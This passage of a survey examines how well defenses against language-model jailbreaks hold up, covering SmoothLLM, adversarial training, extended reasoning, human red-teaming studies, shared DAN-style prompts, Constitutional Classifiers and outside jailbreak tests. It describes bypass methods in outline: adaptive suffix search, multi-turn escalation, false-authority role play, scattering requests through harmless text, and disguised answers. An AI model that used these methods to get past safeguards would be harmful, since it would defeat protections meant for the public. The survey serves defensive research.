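If an attack succeeds on each altered copy independently with probability $p$, its chance of succeeding on more than half of ten copies is about 0.6% when $p$ is 0.2 and about 97% when $p$ is 0.8. Smoothing therefore weakens attacks that usually fail on altered copies but strengthens those that usually succeed. The defense depends on attackers not finding prompts that still work with a few typing errors.

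The search that produced the fragile suffixes didn't test whether they would survive random changes. An attacker who knows about the defense could look for a suffix with a low average loss over many such changes, as Athalye and colleagues did for images. Testing each candidate on ten altered copies would increase a standard GCG run from 256,000 evaluations of the model to about 2.6 million, which is a lot of computation but still feasible. A readable role-play prompt may not need this extra testing, because models usually understand text with typos. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), a survey, says that attacks on the meaning of a prompt get past defenses that work on tokens.

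*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the SmoothLLM work as a chapter, reports that PAIR succeeds less often against SmoothLLM and that two automated attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, almost never succeed. SmoothLLM's developers ran these tests themselves, using general-purpose attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not include SmoothLLM among the twelve defenses they retested, so the evidence for it resembles the evidence for many image defenses before outsiders attacked them.

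*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, and trains a component to choose a suitable rewrite for each prompt. The paper reports that, across three models and three attacks, this defense balanced safety and usefulness better than the defenses it was compared with. Rewriting should remove gibberish, but a rewrite that preserves a question will also preserve a persuasive story around it. Random noise can overwhelm an attack on an image because the attack is a small change to the image, but a jailbreak may be the whole content of the prompt.

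### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the image defense that held up best, and it is natural to try it on chatbots. Much depends on when the developer computes the attacks. One option is to collect a fixed set $A$ of attacked inputs and train on it. The other, which Mądry and colleagues used for images, is to attack the model afresh at each step. With $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, the two objectives are

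$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x',y)\in A} L(\theta, x', y), \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the fixed version, training changes the weights but not the attacks. A chatbot trained on stop-sign requests in Base64 can score perfectly by refusing anything in Base64, but it may still answer the same requests in another encoding. If the developer instead optimizes attacks against the current weights throughout training, this shortcut stops working because the attacker switches to whatever still succeeds.

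The attack used in adversarial training must also be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that many image defenses that combined adversarial training with other techniques were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the training attack often fails to find adversarial examples, the model does not learn to resist a stronger attack.

Jain and colleagues added a fixed set of harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals, to the training data of a small Llama model. GCG prompts succeeded 96% of the time with or without the extra data. Nasr and colleagues broke three defenses that trained on attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), with success rates of 96% to 100%. They compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained on precomputed or weak attacks. In their view, only optimizing attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only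 against the kinds of attack used in training.

The main obstacle to training on text attacks is the computation needed to find them. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps to attack an image during training, while finding a single GCG suffix can take hours on several processors. Jain and colleagues therefore judged it infeasible to train on GCG attacks.

It takes less computation to perturb the vectors that represent the tokens, which are continuous and allow ordinary gradient steps. Zou and colleagues found attacks of this kind relatively easy to construct. Jain and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues trained language models on such perturbations in 2019 to improve performance rather than security. Because the perturbed vectors usually correspond to no actual text, resistance to small perturbations would be useful only if it carried over to prompts that a user can type,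 including prompts that look nothing like the original request.

Even with a fast and powerful attack, a developer has to choose what the attacker may change. A chatbot trained against every 20-token suffix might resist suffixes very well, but that training would not necessarily help against a request rewritten as fiction. The lack of a perturbation budget therefore makes defenses harder to train as well as to test.

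### More reasoning at run time

The best evidence that language models might be defended more successfully than image models comes from models that reason before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation on each reply. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell toward zero, though with "important exceptions". The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tailor the reasoning to the attacks.

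This method has no close parallel among the standard image defenses. An ordinary classifier does the same computation for every picture, whereas a reasoning model can use extra time to work out what a disguised request means. If that is why the method works, it could help against attacks no one anticipated during training.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason longer. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

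A simple calculation shows how this reversal could happen. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 0.2% chance of containing something harmful, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step does is

$$1 - 0.998^{n},$$

which is about 18% for 100 steps and 86% for 1,000. The final answer could still be a refusal, so a company that hides the reasoning would see an improvement where one that displays it would see a decline.

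*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. It proposes that a model can apply its safety rules to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. Training the model on attacked data first, even briefly, could therefore make run-time reasoning more effective. On this account, reasoning supplements adversarial training but doesn't replace it, and prompts that differ enough from the training data could remain a problem regardless of how much reasoning the model does.

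Some of the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke did extra computation on each picture, which made gradients unusable without making the classifier much more robust. Longer reasoning could likewise make automated attacks slower or less reliable without eliminating the prompts that work. It would then protect much less than automated tests suggest against an attacker who can find those prompts another way, such as by asking a skilled person. Having skilled people attack the model as well would help check for this.

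The competition run by Nasr and colleagues offers a rough comparison, although it concerns prompt injection. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning mode in five undefended scenarios. In three of them, a larger share of submissions succeeded when reasoning was on. The competition was not designed to test the effect of reasoning, and differences in who attempted each scenario could easily explain the result. Still, it suggests that any benefit from reasoning was too small to show up consistently against human attackers.

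## Human attackers and deployed systems

People can often beat programs at writing jailbreaks, as they did at prompt injection in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues. Evidence about human-written jailbreaks comes from paid attackers and from prompts that ordinary users shared online.

### People against six programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attackers were experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each had a chat window, no access to the model's internals and at most 30 minutes per request. If one person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted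 it.

The researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Human attackers still had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defenses where the researchers could run both. They could not run the automated attacks on the fourth defense, Cygnet, because it was closed. Its developers had reported that no automated attack worked, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

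Automated tests also ranked two defenses in the wrong order. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than a related defense called RR, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often than RR.

These gaps don't show how much of the advantage came from the attackers being human. People could send as many messages as they liked, while the programs could send only one, and 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison for reasons like this. Most of their red teamers had also tested at least three leading models before, so an ordinary user would probably do worse.

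Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In a separate test, the red teamers, none of whom had technical experience in biosecurity, attacked a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, but it was lower than their rate against any of the other defenses, even though they had no time limit.

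More recent figures separate the effect of extra messages from the attacker's skill a little better. The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer exchanges. The longer exchanges often raised the attack success rate, for example from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but the rate fell for three Amazon models.

### What a conversation adds

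An attacker who talks to a chatbot designs a strategy more than a string of text. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the attacker's messages and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ the replies, the strategy $A$ picks each message in light of everything so far:

$$u_t = A(u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

Attackers can also adjust an image after seeing a classifier's output, but the classifier processes each image independently. A chatbot processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, each time it responds. Someone who wants help with the stop sign could start by asking how road crews maintain signs and then move closer to the real question. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next request, so the model writes part of the attack.

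Role play and persuasion also work through meaning. A user who claims to work for the highway department gives the chatbot a reason to answer, whereas a pixel change of 8/255 is no reason to call a cat "guacamole". If the user's claim is true, answering may even be correct. The model usually can't check the claim, so its mistake may be to believe a lie, as people sometimes do. Human attackers know a good deal about which stories people believe, and a model trained on human writing may respond to many of the same ones. A token search that only optimizes for an agreeable opening phrase starts without that knowledge.

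This advantage may not last, because researchers can turn human techniques into programs. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreak prompts, then presents a prototype that generates such prompts automatically.

### Jailbreaks that people shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared through Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts. Most shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as ordinary shared prompts, and often combined several techniques.

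The researchers tested the jailbreaks on six models then available, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Some of the successes are less alarming than they sound, because the area with the highest success rate was political lobbying, where it isn't obvious that a model should refuse.

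After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. If so, it probably detected specific wording better than the underlying technique.

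This is one of the few results on human-written jailbreaks that looks like a classic perturbation, since a small edit changes the system's response. However, these edits started from prompts that someone had already designed as attacks, whereas an image attack starts from an ordinary picture.

### From a model to a deployed system

Besides filtering prompts and replies, a company that offers a chatbot may look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and later monitoring among its layers of defense. It also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. OpenAI uses similar layers and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk.

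An attack on such a system has to get a useful answer past every filter, and the attacker has to keep an account open while looking for one. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 0.1% chance that the company closes the account. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and for 10,000 attempts it is about 0.005%. An attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time and money. Monitoring can therefore make an attack expensive without removing the prompt that would work.

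For a deployed system, it matters how much a jailbreak helps attackers, as well as whether one exists. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks uses four factors: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. In one of its examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a security flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would get a serious rating if nobody else could find the flaw yet, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. The definition of an adversarial example can't distinguish these cases, because the prompt and the reply are identical in both.

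### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented protection of this kind is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The company's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. They used a language model to generate examples from it, disguised many of these with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results, one for prompts and one for replies. The reply classifier makes a prediction at every token and can stop an answer partway through.

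The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine contained answers to more than six.

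They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of ten good answers would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can ask again, so this calculation only illustrates why a partial jailbreak may be much less useful than a universal one.

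The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. But people spent those thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results provide little evidence of how well the usable version would have held up.

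Many of the best reports came from exploiting the scoring. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover many of the points the automatic grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues believe these answers would have helped an attacker less than their scores suggest. They also tested a sample of the participants' prompts on other versions of the system. On these prompts, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, a safety-trained model to 14%, and a safety-trained model with both classifiers to 0.5%.

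This makes the deployed system more like the image case than a bare chatbot is, because the attacker has to fool an actual classifier with two possible labels, rather than one that is only supposed to exist inside the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later got past the original design by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Two of these attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative losses (or "jailbreak taxes") of 56% and 34%. The researchers worried that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less.

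Their remedy was an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation it needed by adding a first stage that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The table shows computation relative to the original two-classifier design. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

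| System | Computing cost | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the original design. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version, and the one high-risk flaw they found took 30 hours.

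All of these are Anthropic's own results, and the counts are too small to rank the systems by security. If the production version were no better than the two-stage system, we would expect 198,000 attempts to reveal 1.7 high-risk flaws, and they would reveal one or none almost half the time. Even if it were no better than the original design, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. Both estimates treat attempts as independent. The reduction in cost is much better established. The zeros cover only participants in the bounty program. According to a footnote, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

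### How long experts need

Government testers have measured more directly how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier system took an expert 10 minutes, and jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

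Part of that increase arose because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new method. Blocking published jailbreaks is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how long an expert would have needed to invent a new attack on the earlier system.

Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of the institute, reports that breaking a model's safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can remove the surrounding filters, and the developer can't update copies that other people hold. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute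 concludes that the effort a company puts into its defenses matters more than capability.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks may therefore be catching up with human experts, who had needed hours to jailbreak these systems.

### Tests of systems from 2026

Two outside tests of recent OpenAI models suggest that a few hours can still be enough to find a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent that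 describes OpenAI's system card. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the independent nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In July, FAR.AI's researchers combined known jailbreak techniques automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, for an attack that worked in every field tested, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

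Expert testers repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 before launch, but it later did very well against recombined public techniques. Both results can be right because OpenAI changed the system between the tests and the institute's experts could invent attacks. FAR.AI warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from programs instructed to break earlier models, which makes those models look worse than Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps show whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks.

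The system card also describes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adapt over several messages and the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. A model that independently resists each attempt with probability 0.915 would resist ten in a row only 41% of the time. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. The tests left out the classifiers that guard the public product, so they measure the resistance that comes from the model's own training rather than what a user would face.

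### Rising costs and tests that outsiders can't repeat

Making jailbreaks harder is arguably progress, because most attackers have limited time, money and skill. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce every year. It argues that strong protection on the leading systems can still delay misuse and create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be valuable even if there is proof that an adversarial example defeats it.

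But people can use a jailbreak without doing the work of finding it. If an expert spends seven hours on an attack and shares it with 100 people, that averages about four minutes of work per person. People readily shared jailbreaks on the forums that Shen and colleagues studied, and the five best prompts there worked for most questions. How much a system is protected by a jailbreak taking seven hours to find therefore depends on how soon the company notices the attack and blocks it, including reworded versions.

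Expert time also has the same weakness as a robustness score for an image classifier, because a better attack can always lower it. Researchers can address this for image classifiers by attacking the same published network again years later, but they usually can't do that with a commercial chatbot. Rando and colleagues object that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test. Their objection is supported by the GPT-5.5 case, where OpenAI updated its safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

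The most informative tests also depend on access that few people have. For one set of tests, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defenses so that testers could examine the others separately. This access makes the tests harder than any an outsider could run through a chat window, but it also means that no outsider can repeat them.

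Secrecy and frequent updates make real attacks harder, so a company has good reasons for both. They also make it hard to tell whether a newer safeguard is stronger or just faced weaker attackers. Finding out would require the same people to attack the old and new versions under the same conditions, which they can do only if the company keeps the old one running.
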